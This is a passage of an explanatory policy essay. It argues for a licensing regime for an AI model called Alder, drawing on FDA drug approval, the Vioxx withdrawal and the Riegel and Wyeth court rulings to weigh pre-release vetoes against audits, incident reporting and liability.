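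### Binding standards and the veto

In September 2026, a coalition of 20 organisations wrote to Senate leaders to ask for mandatory government standards and independent audits, arguing that voluntary transparency was not enough. Its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts. The coalition also called for more examination of models before companies use them internally or release them, and for states to keep the right to set stricter rules.

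Government standards would fix a serious weakness of the state laws by preventing Alder's developer from rewriting its own limits. But the letter does not say that officials must approve each model. If a company could release a model first and face a penalty later, only the penalty would deter it from violating the standard. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty is $1 million in California and $600 million in the EU. A company that expected to earn more than that from a launch might still take the risk. Larger fines have the same limit as liability, because no company can pay more than it has. For the weapon case, a binding standard therefore needs a way to stop the release.

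### How drug law combines them

Drug law combines a veto with most of the other rules. The FDA must approve a drug before it is sold, and the company must then report serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days. Patients can sue, and the FDA can withdraw its approval.

Merck's painkiller Vioxx shows why approval alone is not enough. The FDA approved it in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Doctors could rarely have traced a single heart attack to Vioxx, but the trial's comparison group made the higher risk visible. Merck later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle patients' claims.

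A licensing law would have to specify whether approval protects a company from such claims, and the Supreme Court has ruled differently for different products. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that FDA approval of a high-risk medical device blocks most lawsuits under state law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a patient sue over a drug whose label the FDA had approved. The drug rule seems better for AI, because if a hazard licence protected Alder's developer from all lawsuits, patients could not sue over medical advice that no regulator had examined.

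For Alder, Congress could limit the veto to severe hazards and use the other rules to support it. The developer's safety framework would become part of its application, and the promises in the framework would become licence conditions that the developer could not change alone. An auditor assigned by the regulator would check those conditions. The developer would have to report a newly discovered dangerous ability within 72 hours, even if no one had used it, and the regulator could then restrict Alder. Medical advice would stay outside the veto. Doctors would grade samples of the advice after release, the regulator could order corrections, and patients could still sue.

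Congress could sensibly start with reports and audits for medical advice and add the veto once it knew which tests predicted harm, because mistakes there soon provide evidence. Waiting would be riskier for biological weapons, where the evidence might be an attack.
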